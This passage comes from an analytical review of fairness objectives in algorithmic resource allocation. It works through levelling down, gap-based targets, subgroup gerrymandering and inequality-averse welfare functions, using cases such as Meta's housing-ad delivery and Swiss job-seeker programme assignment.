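The adjusted PPO system earned a higher total, but 90% of it still came from one crop and the worst crop got almost nothing. Siddique and colleagues nevertheless describe the adjusted systems as both fair and efficient. A likely reason for the imbalance is that the second network learned mostly from a system that rarely visited the other crops, so it had few examples of fairer behavior. Retraining did not reliably fix the problem, since it also left the worst crop near zero with two other learning algorithms.

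*A General Incentives-Based Framework for Fairness in Multi-agent Resource Allocation* (Kumar and Yeoh, 2025) builds fairness into a trained system without a second network. The system already predicts how much each person would gain from each action. For each prediction, the method calculates how much fairness would improve if only that person gained the predicted amount, and mixes this *fairness gain* with the original prediction. A central program then chooses the allocation with the highest combined total.

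If the fairness function is the sum of logarithms and each person would gain one unit, the fairness gain is log 2 = 0.69 for the person with 1 unit and log(17/16) = 0.06 for the person with 16. Both gains are positive, so the method so far gives well-off people no reason to hold back. Kumar and Yeoh therefore add a correction that compares each person's fairness gain with the average fairness gain if someone else took the same action. For the person with 16 units, that average is 0.34, so the correction is negative.

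An example in which four agents compete for one job over 100 rounds shows why this matters. The holder earns 1 per round, but a round in which the job changes hands earns nothing. If one agent keeps the job, it earns 100 and the others earn nothing. If the agents swap constantly, they earn 50 in total. The best fair solution is for each agent to hold the job for one long period, which earns each of them 24. The method came close to this result after the researchers searched for suitable settings.

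The correction can also waste resources. Suppose there are four units for the four people in groups A and B, and each person can receive at most one. If only fairness counts and the correction has a weight of 0.4, the person at 16 gets a negative score, so one unit goes unused even though giving it to that person would harm nobody.

Kumar and Yeoh tested the method on real data in two settings. In the first, they simulated 1,000 shared taxis in Manhattan using records of morning requests. They tried to equalise service between pairs of neighbourhoods, and trips between drivers. For drivers, the method balanced fairness and service better than an earlier method designed for taxis. For passengers, it beat the basic version of the earlier method and matched the improved version. At high fairness weights, the improved version made drivers' trips more unequal than they were with no adjustment.

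The second test assigned homeless households to one of four types of help, using predictions of how likely each household was to become homeless again. The researchers repeated it for 38 ways of grouping households, by features such as race, gender and family size. For 90% of these groupings, the method could reduce the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, of the groups' average risks by 60%. These are predicted risks, so the test doesn't show what would have happened to the households. The Gini coefficient can also fall because a group does worse.

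Kumar and Yeoh's 2026 method learns the long-term effects on fairness instead of estimating them from current totals. One version trains separate networks for benefit and fairness, so an agency can change the balance between them without retraining. Another trains only the fairness network and combines it with the agency's existing system.

### Limits on inequality in place of a welfare score

In *Beyond Scalar Welfare*, Nguyen, Pham and colleagues object to any objective that combines fairness and efficiency in one number, because such a number hides who is badly off. They instead maximise the total subject to a limit on inequality. To measure inequality, they ignore anyone within a range around the mean, record how far everyone else falls outside it, and calculate how much of this excess would have to move for everyone to have the same amount.

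The measure has a serious flaw, because it is zero whenever everyone's excess is equal, however large. If two people have 1 and two have 14, everyone is 6.5 from the mean, so the measure is zero. If one unit moves from a person at 14 to a person at 1, the measure rises, although Nguyen and colleagues say it satisfies the transfer principle. Swapping two people's outcomes doesn't change the measure, so it also doesn't show who is badly off. The list of each person's excess is more useful, and a designer could report it alongside any of the objectives above.

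### From simulation to practice

The methods differ in whom they protect and in how realistic their tests were:

| Method | Protects | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Blandin and Kash | Groups | Simulated loans |
| Killian and colleagues | Groups | Simulations, partly based on health data |
| Tu and colleagues | Individuals | Simulated machine replacement |
| Kumar and Yeoh, 2025 | Individuals or groups | Real taxi and homelessness data, and a simulated job |
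| Kumar and Yeoh, 2026 | Individuals | Simulated allocation problems |
| Pardeshi and colleagues | Individuals | Simulation of 50 people |
| Xu and colleagues | Individuals | Two computer games |
| Siddique and colleagues | Whatever the designer scores separately | Simulated species, crops and other resources |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Individuals | Two computer games |
| Zhao and colleagues | Groups, with a rule for similar individuals | Computer experiments |

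SAHELI already uses restless bandits in the field, but its objective is a plain sum. The method of Killian and colleagues would be the easiest of these to add to such a system, because it would keep the existing ranking within each group and change only the number of calls per group.

The main risk is an error in a group's estimated value. Water filling gives the next unit to whichever group appears worst off, so one such error can redirect much of the budget. These errors are most likely for small groups, because the programme has less data on them. Before changing any calls, an agency could recalculate the split many times with slightly different estimates and check whether the same groups gain each time.

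## What happens when an optimiser is scored on the gap between groups?

An agency concerned about the gap between groups A and B may simply tell its allocator to minimise it. At the start, group A (4 and 16) averages 10 and group B (1 and 9) averages 5, so the gap is 5. Many allocations would reduce it, including some terrible ones.

One way to close the gap is to halve the welfare of everyone in group A. They are left with 2 and 8, so both groups average 5. Nobody has gained, and total welfare has fallen from 30 to 20.

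Another way is to take 2.5 units from the person at 4 in group A and give them to the person at 9 in group B. This halves the gap but raises the mean log deviation from 0.426 to 0.610. Moving the 2.5 units from the person at 16 to the person at 1 would also halve the gap, but would lower the mean log deviation to 0.155. An optimiser scored only on the gap gets the same score for either transfer, so it will choose the harmful one whenever that is slightly cheaper. If it could move welfare only between the people at 4 and 9, it would continue until the person at 4 had nothing, because even then a gap of 1 would remain.

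The table shows how other objectives rate the two changes. The last three rows use the between-group prioritarian function, with aversion β between groups and ω within them.

| Objective | Start | Halve group A | Move 2.5 from 4 to 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between means (lower is better) | 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Mean log deviation (lower is better) | 0.426 | 0.367 | 0.610 |
| β = 1, ω = 0 (higher is better) | 7.07 | 5.00 | 7.40 |
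| β = 2, ω = 0.5 (higher is better) | 5.54 | 4.24 | 5.65 |
| β = 2, ω = 1 (higher is better) | 4.36 | 3.43 | 4.01 |

An index of total inequality rules out the harmful transfer but favours halving group A's welfare, because it doesn't measure how much people have. A welfare function that rises whenever anyone's welfare rises never favours a change in which some people lose and nobody gains. But when ω = 0, it depends only on the group means, so it favours the transfer from 4 to 9.

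Strong enough aversion to inequality within groups can prevent this. At β = 2, setting ω = 1 rules out the transfer of 2.5 units, but ω = 0.5 does not. Even with ω = 1, the optimiser would make the transfer of 0.3 units described earlier. Only setting β = ω, which removes group priority, rules out every transfer from a poorer person to a richer one. A designer who wants some group priority must therefore accept small transfers of this kind or forbid them with a separate constraint.

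### Minimising only the between-group component

In 2018, Speicher and colleagues compared two classifiers that must meet the same accuracy requirement. One minimises the whole of an additively decomposable inequality index, and the other minimises only its between-group component. They proved that if the two end up with different between-group components, the second classifier has more inequality within groups and more inequality overall than the first.

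The first classifier by definition has the lowest overall inequality, and the smallest between-group component if several classifiers tie. The second classifier minimises only the between-group component, so its between-group component is smaller than the first's. If its overall inequality were no higher than the first's, the first would not meet its definition. The second classifier's overall inequality must therefore be higher, and all of the increase must come from inequality within groups.

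Closing the gap between groups can reduce overall inequality and still leave more of it than another option would. Suppose inequality, measured by mean log deviation, starts at 0.426, and an allocator has two options. It can move 2 units from the person with welfare 16 to the person with welfare 1, which leaves a gap of 3 between the groups and a mean log deviation of 0.185. Or it can multiply everyone's welfare by 0.75 in group A and by 1.5 in group B, which closes the gap and leaves a mean log deviation of 0.367. An optimiser that minimises the between-group component chooses the second option, which lowers inequality but leaves about twice as much as the first would.

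Speicher and colleagues also tested whether inequality can rise above its starting point. They used records of 5,786 criminal defendants that the news organisation ProPublica published when it investigated COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict reoffending. Their own models predicted who would commit another crime within two years. They scored benefits from 0 to 2 as before, counting a wrong high-risk label as an undeserved refusal. As they varied one model's cutoff between the two labels, overall inequality at c = 2 reached almost 0.6, while the component between groups defined by race and sex never rose much above 0.01.

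They then applied an existing method that equalises one kind of error between white and non-white defendants, namely labelling people high risk who do not go on to reoffend. As they tightened the constraint, inequality among white defendants rose almost continuously. Overall inequality rose over part of the range, and at some settings it was higher than with no constraint. This was one method on one dataset, so it shows that the problem can occur but not that it is common.

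One solution is to limit the whole index. In *A Fair Empirical Risk Minimization with Generalized Entropy*, Jin, Gim and colleagues (2023) minimise a classifier's errors while keeping overall inequality under a ceiling. The ceiling also limits the between-group component, because neither component can be negative. A ceiling set at the starting level of 0.426 would rule out the transfer from 4 to 9, but it would still allow the allocator to halve group A's welfare.

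### Levelling down

Halving group A's welfare is an example of levelling down. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that common fairness methods level down by default. They imagine a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white ones. Its developers can first flag more borderline Black patients as high risk, which catches more cancers but also causes more false alarms. Once there are too many false alarms, the developers can close the rest of the gap by flagging fewer white patients, but this misses more cancers among white patients and benefits no Black patient.

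A parity rule requires two rates to be equal without fixing their level. Demographic parity, for example, requires a system to select the same fraction of each group, which could be 10% or 90%. Software therefore takes a second step and picks the most accurate classifier that meets the rule.

Suppose a model approves everyone whose chance of repaying a loan is above 50%. Refusing someone with a 51% chance lowers the expected accuracy of that decision by only 2 percentage points (from 51% to 49%), while refusing someone with a 70% chance lowers it by 40. Reversing borderline decisions, in either group, therefore loses the least accuracy. If the groups are the same size and people's chances are evenly spread around the cutoff, the accuracy lost by changing a group's approval rate grows with the square of the change. To close a gap of 20 points, the software can raise one group's rate by 10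 and lower the other's by 10, for a loss proportional to 10² + 10² = 200. Raising the lower rate by the full 20 points would lose twice as much accuracy, since 20² = 400.

Mittelstadt and colleagues ran sample code from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360. In each example they report, the worse-off group's rate rose and the better-off group's rate fell. In other studies, every group did worse. For example, *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues, 2022) reports that existing fairness methods made image classifiers worse for all groups, with the largest decline for the groups the classifiers had served best. According to Mittelstadt and colleagues, one reason was that these methods did not measure error rates on held-out data. Large image models can fit their training data perfectly, so their errors on that data can't be used to tell which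 model is fairer.

In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, Tomar (2025) found a similar loss on four prediction tasks built from US census surveys. One method set a different cutoff for each group so that their error rates would match. Accuracy fell by 13.3 percentage points both for the whole population and for the worst-off group defined by race and sex, a loss few agencies would accept. When this method narrowed a gap, it kept accuracy within one point of the original model's in only 1.7% of cases.

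The best evidence against general levelling down comes from *Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025). They applied eight fairness methods to 32 tasks, such as predicting credit risk or the need for health care, with groups defined by a single attribute. The disadvantaged group's selection rate rose significantly in 64.1% of the 256 combinations of method and task, and fell in 3.1%. The advantaged group's rate fell in 52.0%. They call this a zero-sum trade between the groups.

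The two positions are closer than they seem, because Mittelstadt and colleagues also object to one group's losses when the other group could gain without them. Chen and colleagues provide evidence that many of the losses were unnecessary. When they applied the best of the eight methods only to the disadvantaged group, that group still gained, the advantaged group kept its selection rate, and accuracy was about the same. *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* (2026) provides similar evidence from three datasets, where training with a penalty for unfairness produced models that could have been better for some group without being worse for any other.

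Mittelstadt and colleagues propose replacing parity with a minimum rate for every group, so that lowering a group's rate never helps to meet the requirement. They tested this on census data, with a model that predicts who earns more than $50,000. As they tightened the parity rule, the advantaged group's selection rate kept falling. As they raised the minimum rate, the disadvantaged group's rate rose until it matched the other group's, and then both rose together. For the same degree of equality, raising the minimum usually reduced accuracy more than tightening the parity rule did.

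Most of these results come from classifiers that can approve any number of people, but an allocator usually has a fixed supply. If two groups of 100 applicants compete for 100 flats, and their approval rates are 70% and 30%, the lower rate can't rise unless the higher one falls. Equalising the rates would move 20 flats from one group to the other, which is redistribution rather than levelling down. Even Chen and colleagues' one-sided method approved about one more person per hundred than applying the method to everyone did, and somebody would have to fund those extra approvals.

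A fixed supply doesn't remove the danger completely. An allocator scored on the gap can leave part of the supply unused. If it has to use everything, it can give group A's share to the members who gain least from it, because a smaller gain for group A means a smaller gap.

### An allocator in use: Meta's housing ads

Meta's advertising system allocates people's attention, and since a settlement in 2022 it has had to control a gap between groups. The US Department of Justice had accused Meta of discriminating in how it delivered housing ads. Under the settlement, Meta compares each group's share of an ad's impressions (the times the ad appears on someone's screen) with the group's share of impressions in the eligible audience. If men account for half of the eligible impressions but 40% of an ad's impressions, the gap is 10 percentage points. The system reduces such gaps by changing how much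 it bids to show the ad to each user.

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, tested the system from outside by running 36 ads for products and services such as golf, insurance and university courses, each once with the system and once without it. They spent $20 on each run and switched the system on by labelling the ad as a housing ad. Without it, the racial gap was above 10% in all 18 pairs that measured race. With it, the gap was always below 10%, and in 15 pairs it was below 5%.

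The average number of people reached also fell by 9.82%, and the cost of reaching each person rose by 12.02%. Six of the pairs advertised a hair product that Meta's system tended to show to Black women. In four of these pairs, both of the groups compared saw less of the ad, an example of levelling down in a deployed allocator. The sample was small, and the two ads in each pair went to different randomly chosen audiences, so competition from other advertisers may explain part of the difference.

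A simulation in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) suggests why this happens. It models an ad platform on which competition among advertisers affects the cost of reaching each group. When this effect was large, a parity rule lowered men's benefit and left women's unchanged, because the platform's cheapest way to comply was to show the ad to fewer men. Requiring the platform to show the ad as often as before prevented the loss.

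Imana and colleagues also tried dividing an ad's budget between groups. This reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost. The losses therefore came from how Meta closed the gap and were not inevitable.

The settlement also lets Meta meet the target without helping many people. It allows the racial gap to exceed 10% for 19% of the housing ads that have at least 1,000 impressions. Imana and colleagues examined about 33,000 political ads, for which Meta publishes data, and found that the largest 19% accounted for 79% of all impressions. If housing ads follow a similar pattern, Meta could leave most impressions uncorrected and still comply. Imana and colleagues do not claim that Meta does this.

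### Helping the easiest cases

The settlement's target also counts impressions rather than people. As Imana and colleagues point out, an ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman has no measured gap by sex. An optimiser could therefore meet the target by repeatedly showing the ad to the few women who are cheapest to reach.

The same thing can happen whenever some members of the worse-off group are easier to help than others. Suppose the allocator can help only one person in group B. It can raise the person at 9 by 4 units or the person at 1 by only 2, perhaps because that person is ill or lives far from any services. Helping the person at 9 reduces the gap between the groups from 5 to 3, while helping the person at 1 reduces it only to 4. An optimiser scored on the gap therefore helps the person at 9, and the worst-off person in the population gets nothing.

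Giving group B stronger priority through β does not change which person the allocator helps, because both belong to group B. The choice depends only on ω. At ω = 0, group B's score is its mean, which rises more if the allocator helps the person at 9. Above an ω of about 0.4, helping the person at 1 raises the score more. At ω = 1, it gives group B a score of √(3 × 9) = 5.20, compared with √(1 × 13) = 3.61 for helping the person at 9. Requiring a minimum average for group B has the same weakness as scoring the gap, because the allocator can reach that average by helping only the easiest cases.

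The diabetes planner that divides glucose monitors between groups is open to this problem because it maximises the plain sum of benefits inside each group. The parity methods that Mittelstadt and colleagues describe also select the easiest cases. They approve borderline members of the disadvantaged group first, such as loan applicants who almost qualified, because this reduces accuracy the least. None of these studies measured how badly off the chosen people were compared with the rest of their group, so the evidence for this failure is weaker than for levelling down.

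### Gaps hidden in subgroups

An allocator can also close every gap in its objective and open a larger one elsewhere. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) named this problem after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party. In its example, half of a population is black and half is white, and half of each race is male. A classifier approves all black men and all white women, and rejects everyone else. Its approval rate is 50% for each race and each sex, but zero for black women and white men.

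Groups A and B can show the same pattern. Suppose each group has one man and one woman, and the allocator gives 14 units each to the man in A and the woman in B, leaving 1 unit each for the others. The total is still 30, and both groups and both sexes average 7.5. But the mean log deviation is 0.695, far above the original 0.426.

Checking every combination of attributes soon becomes impractical, since just 18 yes-or-no attributes give 262,144 combinations. Kearns and colleagues prove that finding the worst-treated subgroup is as hard as a well-known learning problem for which nobody expects a fast method that always works. They also note that nobody can protect every possible subgroup, because the people a classifier gets wrong always form a subgroup that it treats badly. They therefore protect only subgroups that a simple rule can describe.

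One method is a game between two programs. An auditor searches for the subgroup with the largest violation, and a learner then changes the classifier to reduce it. They repeat this many times, and the final system chooses at random among the classifiers the learner produced. On data about crime in American communities, the method roughly equalised one kind of error across subgroups defined by 18 attributes, and the classifiers still made useful predictions. However, the method measures a violation by multiplying the gap by the subgroup's share of the population, so a gap of 50 points for 1% of people counts the same as a gap of 1 point for half of them.

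*Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) argues that there is no clear point at which to stop dividing people into smaller groups. In its example, 6 religions, 7 races, 20 countries of origin and 3 sexual orientations make 2,520 combinations. Each combination would need a large sample, which is hard to obtain.

How often gerrymandering happens by accident is less clear. Tomar looked at cases in which a fairness method had narrowed the gap by race or by sex by at least one percentage point. In 69.9% of them, either the gap between groups defined by both race and sex grew by at least one point, or accuracy in the worst-off of these groups fell by at least half a point. Rerunning the original model with a different random seed and a slightly different sample, but no fairness method, gave a rate of 55.0%. Leaving out the method with separate cutoffs for each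 group reduced the fairness methods' rate to 46.9%, so for the remaining methods together, the damage was no more common than it was from ordinary variation between runs.

An agency has good reason to check combined groups, but it should rerun the system a few times before concluding that a fairness target has harmed one of them.

### Noisy averages in small groups

When groups are small, their measured success rates can differ by chance even if the programme works equally well for all of them. Suppose a programme has a 50% chance of helping each person, and there are 20 groups of 25 people. A group's success rate will typically differ from 50% by about 10 percentage points. The lowest of the 20 rates will be around 31% and the highest around 69%, so the measured gap will be almost 40 points. With 2,500 people in each group, it would be about 4 points.

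An optimiser scored on this gap will move resources to the groups that did badly by chance. Their rates will probably return to about 50% at the next count, whether or not the extra resources helped, so the agency may conclude that its fairness target is working.

Tomar found this kind of noise in the census tasks. With separate cutoffs, the hardest-hit group's accuracy fell 7.6 points further than the population's in a typical case. This is weak evidence of concentrated harm, because two runs of the unadjusted model already differed by 5.6 points on the same measure. The groups had a median of only 161 people in the test data, and the largest of about a dozen noisy losses will usually look worse than it really is. Which group was worst off also changed in 58.4% of the comparisons between runs in which a combined-group measure had worsened, so an objective that gives priority to "the worst-off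 group" could favour different groups from one run to the next.

The simplest remedy is to exclude groups that are too small to measure. *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* (2025) constrains only subgroups with enough data, which it calls active subgroups, because a smaller subgroup can be treated fairly in the sample but not in the population. Tomar excludes groups with fewer than 25 people in the test data. New York City's rules for auditing hiring software let auditors leave out categories that make up less than 2% of the data.

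Excluding small groups from the comparison removes their members' protection entirely. A designer can instead keep every group but pull each group's estimated average towards the overall average, more strongly for smaller groups. This reduces false gaps but also makes a real gap in a small group look smaller than it is. Giving priority to worse-off individuals doesn't require an average for each group, so a badly-off member of a tiny minority can still receive help.

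### When is the gap the right target?

Speicher and colleagues accept that targeting only the between-group component may be justified for legal reasons or to redress particular prejudices. If housing officers have been turning away qualified applicants because of their race, those applicants have suffered a wrong that ordinary inequality within a racial group does not involve. An index of total inequality does not distinguish between the two, so the fact that ending the discrimination might raise the index is a poor reason to let it continue.

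This reply is convincing, but it supports a narrower target than the difference between group averages. Discrimination means treating people differently when they have the same claim, so the relevant gap is between members of different groups who are in equal need. The people at 4 and 9 are not in equal need, so a transfer from one to the other does not correct discrimination. An agency that compares the groups at each level of need would also notice if the allocator helped only the easiest cases, because the gap among the neediest people would remain.

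Levelling down can sometimes be defensible too. Mittelstadt and colleagues discuss officials in Benton County, Oregon, who stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the state settled whether same-sex couples could marry. Opposite-sex couples lost access to licences and same-sex couples still couldn't get them, but the policy put pressure on the state to treat both equally. They also mention American colleges that have long spent far more on prestigious men's sports than on women's. Few colleges could afford to fund all their teams at that level, so cutting some of the men's funding may be the only way to reach equality.

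The city of Jackson, Mississippi, closed its public swimming pools rather than let Black and white residents swim together, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in *Palmer v. Thompson* (1971). The closure left no gap in access between the groups, as in Benton County. But Jackson's decision expressed contempt for Black residents, while Benton County's was a temporary step towards including people who had been excluded. Any score based on the gap would be the same in both cases, so Mittelstadt and colleagues want developers to justify any levelling down in its context. They think developers will rarely be able to do so in machine learning, where most levelling down is unintentional.

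To pursue equal treatment without scoring the allocator on the gap alone, the agency can limit the gap between groups among people in equal need and have the allocator maximise a welfare function within that limit. A strict limit could still make the allocator withhold a unit that only members of group A can use, so the agency could require a person to review any case in which the allocator would meet the limit by leaving part of the good unused.

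## What happens when an optimiser favours the worse-off individuals?

An allocator that gives priority to worse-off individuals ignores group labels, so its effect on the gap between groups depends on which groups the worst-off people belong to. Take group A (4 and 16) and group B (1 and 9) again, and suppose that each new unit raises welfare by one and goes to whoever is lowest. The first three units bring the person at 1 up to 4, and the gap between the group means falls from 5 to 3.5. Each group now has one person at 4. The next ten units bring both up to 9, and because each group receives five of those units, the gap is still 3.5. After that it shrinks again, because two of the three people at 9 are in group B. It closes for good only when everyone has 16, after 34 units in total.

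Group priority would allocate one of the first 13 units differently, giving it to someone at 9 in group B while a person in group A is still at 8. With aversion β = 2 between groups and ω = 1 within them, the best allocation leaves group A at 8 and 16 and group B at 9 and 10, a gap of 2.5 between the group means.

### Weighing need against benefit

Most goods help some people more than others. Chen, Hooker and Leben (2024), in *Assessing Group Fairness with Social Welfare Optimization*, study an allocator with a fixed number of places, such as job interviews or loans, which either selects a person or rejects them. A rejected person has a baseline welfare of b, and a selected person has b + a, where a is the benefit. Selecting someone raises the score by

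$$\Delta = \frac{(a+b)^{1-\varepsilon} - b^{1-\varepsilon}}{1-\varepsilon} \quad (\varepsilon \ne 1), \qquad \Delta = \log\frac{a+b}{b} \quad (\varepsilon = 1)$$

A person's Δ doesn't depend on who else gets a place, so the allocator maximises welfare by ranking everyone by Δ and selecting from the top until the places run out. At ε = 0, it ranks people by benefit alone. At ε = 1, it ranks them by proportional gain, so a person at 16 who would gain 16 ties with a person at 1 who would gain 1. At ε = 2, the Δ of the person at 1 is sixteen times that of the person at 16.

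To find out what this rule does to groups, they model a disadvantaged "protected" group that makes up a third of the population. Everyone in it has the same baseline, and everyone else has a higher one. Benefits vary evenly within each group, over ranges that differ between three scenarios:

| Scenario | Benefits in the protected group | Benefits for everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Job interviews: protected candidates are less likely to get the job | 0.2 to 1 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
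| University places: some protected applicants gain more than anyone else | 0.2 to 1 | 0.5 to 0.8 |
| Mortgages: a loan would harm a third of protected applicants, who might face eviction | −0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 |

Suppose the allocator has interviews for 60% of all candidates. Demographic parity then means selecting the top 60% of each group. The last person selected gains 0.52 in the protected group and 0.9 in the other. If one of them raised the score by more than the other, the allocator could do better by shifting places towards that person's group, so parity maximises welfare only when the two have the same Δ. At ε = 0, the person who gains 0.9 has the larger one. As ε rises, the lower baseline of the protected candidate counts for more, and the two are equal at ε = 0.833. (Baselines of 0.5 and 1 give almost the same value, 0.84.)

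At any higher ε, including ε = 1 (Nash welfare), the protected group has the higher selection rate. When ε is very large, the allocator selects the whole protected group and only 40% of everyone else. Parity needs a lower ε for university places than for interviews, because the plain sum already includes the large gains of some protected applicants. For mortgages, the ε that gives parity grows without limit as the overall selection rate approaches two-thirds. Beyond that rate no ε gives parity, because an allocator maximising the welfare function never selects anyone whom selection would harm.

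Two other kinds of parity depend on who is qualified, for example who would repay the loan. *Equalized odds*, in the version used here, requires the allocator to select the same share of each group's qualified people. *Predictive rate parity* requires the same share of each group's selected people to be qualified. Chen, Hooker and Leben assume that 50% of the protected group and 65% of everyone else are qualified, which makes 60% overall. They also assume that qualified people benefit more than unqualified people in the same group.

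| Overall selection rate | Demographic parity | Equalized odds | Predictive rate parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Usually at an ε below 1 | Usually at a lower ε than demographic parity | Almost always holds |
| 60% | At ε = 0.833 for interviews | Only if the allocator selects exactly the qualified people | Only if the allocator selects exactly the qualified people |
| 80% | At a higher ε than for 60%, and never for mortgages | Almost always holds | Only at selection rates of 67% for the protected group and 87% for everyone else |

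Predictive rate parity holds without any concern for fairness when places are scarce, because nearly everyone selected is qualified. When places are plentiful, nearly every qualified person gets one, so equalized odds also holds without any concern for fairness. They conclude that predictive rate parity is rarely useful. Parole may be an exception, because a low reoffending rate among released members of the protected group may be a sign that the board holds them to a stricter standard. With a larger ε, more of them would be released.

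The model makes individual priority look more favourable to the disadvantaged group than it often is. Everyone in a group has the same baseline in the model, so the protected group contains all of the worst-off people, and giving them priority is the same as giving the group priority. The baselines of groups A and B, however, overlap. If the allocator can give one unit each to two of the four people, every ε above 0 selects the people with baselines of 1 and 4, one from each group. Demographic parity therefore holds at every such ε, and raising ε further does not help group B.

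### Job seekers in Switzerland

In *Inequality-Averse Outcome-Based Matching* (2026), Körtner and Bach test individual priority on real groups that overlap. Outcome-based matching is the method behind the refugee placement tools, which maximise the predicted total. Körtner and Bach replace that total with the welfare function at different values of ε. Their data cover 62,475 people who registered as unemployed in German-speaking Switzerland in 2003, and they measure welfare as each person's predicted number of months in work. The allocator can assign each person to one of four programmes or to none, but it can't exceed the number of places each programme actually had.

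The table shows the predicted gain in months of work, compared with giving no one a programme. The "foreign" group consists of foreign citizens whose first language is not German, French or Italian, and the "Swiss" group is everyone else.

| | ε = 0 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All job seekers | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Quarter with the worst prospects | 1.91 | 2.27 | 2.48 |
| Quarter with the best prospects | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
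| Swiss group | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Foreign group | 1.09 | 1.32 | 1.47 |

Favouring people with poor prospects involved little sacrifice here because the programmes helped them most. On average, vocational training added 6.4 months of work for the quarter of people with the worst prospects and slightly reduced work for the quarter with the best. Even at ε = 1, only 6% of people received a different assignment than at ε = 0.

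Körtner and Bach also simulated a single programme under different distributions of benefits. Moving from ε = 0 to ε = 1 reduced the average gain by 2.1% when people with poor prospects tended to benefit most, by 10.5% when benefits were unrelated to prospects, and by 22.8% when people with good prospects tended to benefit most. A designer therefore can't assume that the average gain will fall as little in another programme as it did in Switzerland.

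The estimated Swiss gains may be too high, because they were measured with the same predictions used to choose the assignments. An optimiser tends to choose options whose benefits the model has overestimated, a problem known as the winner's curse. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) examines this problem with a simulation of refugee matching.

### Equal gains or smaller gaps?

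Bansak and Martén (2024), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Fairness, and the Distribution of Impact*, judge allocation systems by how much each group gains compared with existing practice. They compare the gains of male and female refugees in Sweden, and check for side effects on outcomes the allocator does not target, such as skills. As Körtner and Bach describe the approach, the policymaker limits the disparity between groups, defined as one minus the ratio of the smaller average gain to the larger. A limit of one-fifth would follow a rule of thumb from American employment law.

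The Swiss allocations would fail this test, and by more as ε rises. The disparity between the Swiss and foreign groups grows from 0.23 at ε = 0 to 0.56 at ε = 1. But the foreign group had worse prospects to begin with, so its larger gains narrow the gap in months worked. Requiring equal gains would have left that gap unchanged. Similarly, if groups A and B each gain 2 units on average, their means rise to 12 and 7, still 5 apart.

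Equal gains are a sensible target for an agency whose main concern is that a new system might neglect one group, but an agency that wants to reduce existing inequality should look at final outcomes. Kasy and Abebe (2020), in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, argue that the leading notions of fairness consider differences between groups but not within them, and propose studying an algorithm's effect on inequality instead. The Swiss study comes close to doing this, since it reports gains by people's prospects as well as by group.

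### When the worst off gain little

Suppose a unit of the good would raise the person at 1 by 0.1 and the person at 4 by 2. The allocator helps the person at 4 when ε = 1, but helps the person at 1 when ε is above about 1.9. Maximin would spend 30 units raising the person at 1 to 4, although the same units would have raised the person at 4 by 60.

Many agencies already allocate as if ε were extremely large, because they rank people by predicted need and do not estimate benefit. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (Sharma and Wilder, 2024) compares this practice with ranking by benefit, using data from five randomised trials of grants for very poor families in India, job training, a liquorice solution for sore throats after surgery, acupuncture for headaches, and small school classes. In most of the trials, people in greater need seemed to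 benefit somewhat more, but benefits varied widely among people with the same level of need.

Sharma and Wilder then simulated a model that could estimate benefits accurately, by letting it see part of the results in advance. Ranking by benefit produced a higher total than ranking by need in all five trials. It usually did better under Nash welfare too, even when they deliberately biased the estimates. They also tested giving extra weight to people in greater need. In most cases where ranking by benefit worked at all, ranking by need did better only if a person at the 75th percentile of need counted at least 4.5 times as much as a person at the 25th.

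Whether a 4.5-fold difference in weight is extreme depends on ε and on how welfare is spread. At ε = 1, a person counts 4.5 times as much as someone who is 4.5 times as well off. At the English health survey's median of 10.95, a person counts 4.5 times as much as someone who is only 15% better off. An agency that adopted the survey value could therefore come close to ranking people by need alone.

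Ranking by benefit was also difficult in practice, because the models often predicted benefits poorly when they had only the information that the trials had collected about participants. For the Indian grants and the sore-throat treatment, ranking by need did at least as well, so an agency that can't tell who will benefit loses little by helping those in greatest need.

Evidence from Kenya supports considering benefit where an agency can predict it. Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues studied a charity's cash transfers there. In *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation* (2025), they conclude that choosing households by poverty alone is unattractive unless the planner's preferences are extremely redistributive. In their 2022 working paper, they compare the half of households predicted to be poorest with the half predicted to gain most. The poorest half consumed 45% less per person, but the transfers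 raised consumption 64% more in the half predicted to gain most. Larger households tended to benefit more and also to be better off without help.

*Your Recourse, My Loss?* (Khotanlou, Larson and Karimi, 2025) shows the same tension in advice to rejected loan applicants. It matches applicants with lenders that have limited capacity, so that each applicant has to change as little as possible to get a loan. When the matching favours the applicants with the lowest utility, total utility falls.

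### Welfare levels near zero

When ε is 1 or more, designers have to keep every welfare level above zero, and how they do this can affect who gets help. Körtner and Bach set a minimum of one millionth of a month of work for every prediction. At ε = 1, raising someone from this minimum to one month adds log 1,000,000 = 13.8 to the score, while raising someone from 4 months to 12 adds 1.1. The allocator would therefore give one month of work to one person at the minimum rather than eight more months each to twelve people at 4 months. If the minimum were one hundredth of a month, raising someone from it to one month would add only 4.6, and the allocator would help the twelve instead.

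Chen, Hooker and Leben suggest adding a constant to everyone's welfare if any level would otherwise be zero or negative, but this also changes the result. With baselines of 0.5 and 1 in the interview example, adding 1 to every level raises the ε that gives demographic parity from about 0.84 to about 1.69. Sharma and Wilder rescale outcomes so that the lowest is 1 before calculating Nash welfare. Anyone who states a value of ε should therefore also state where the scale starts.

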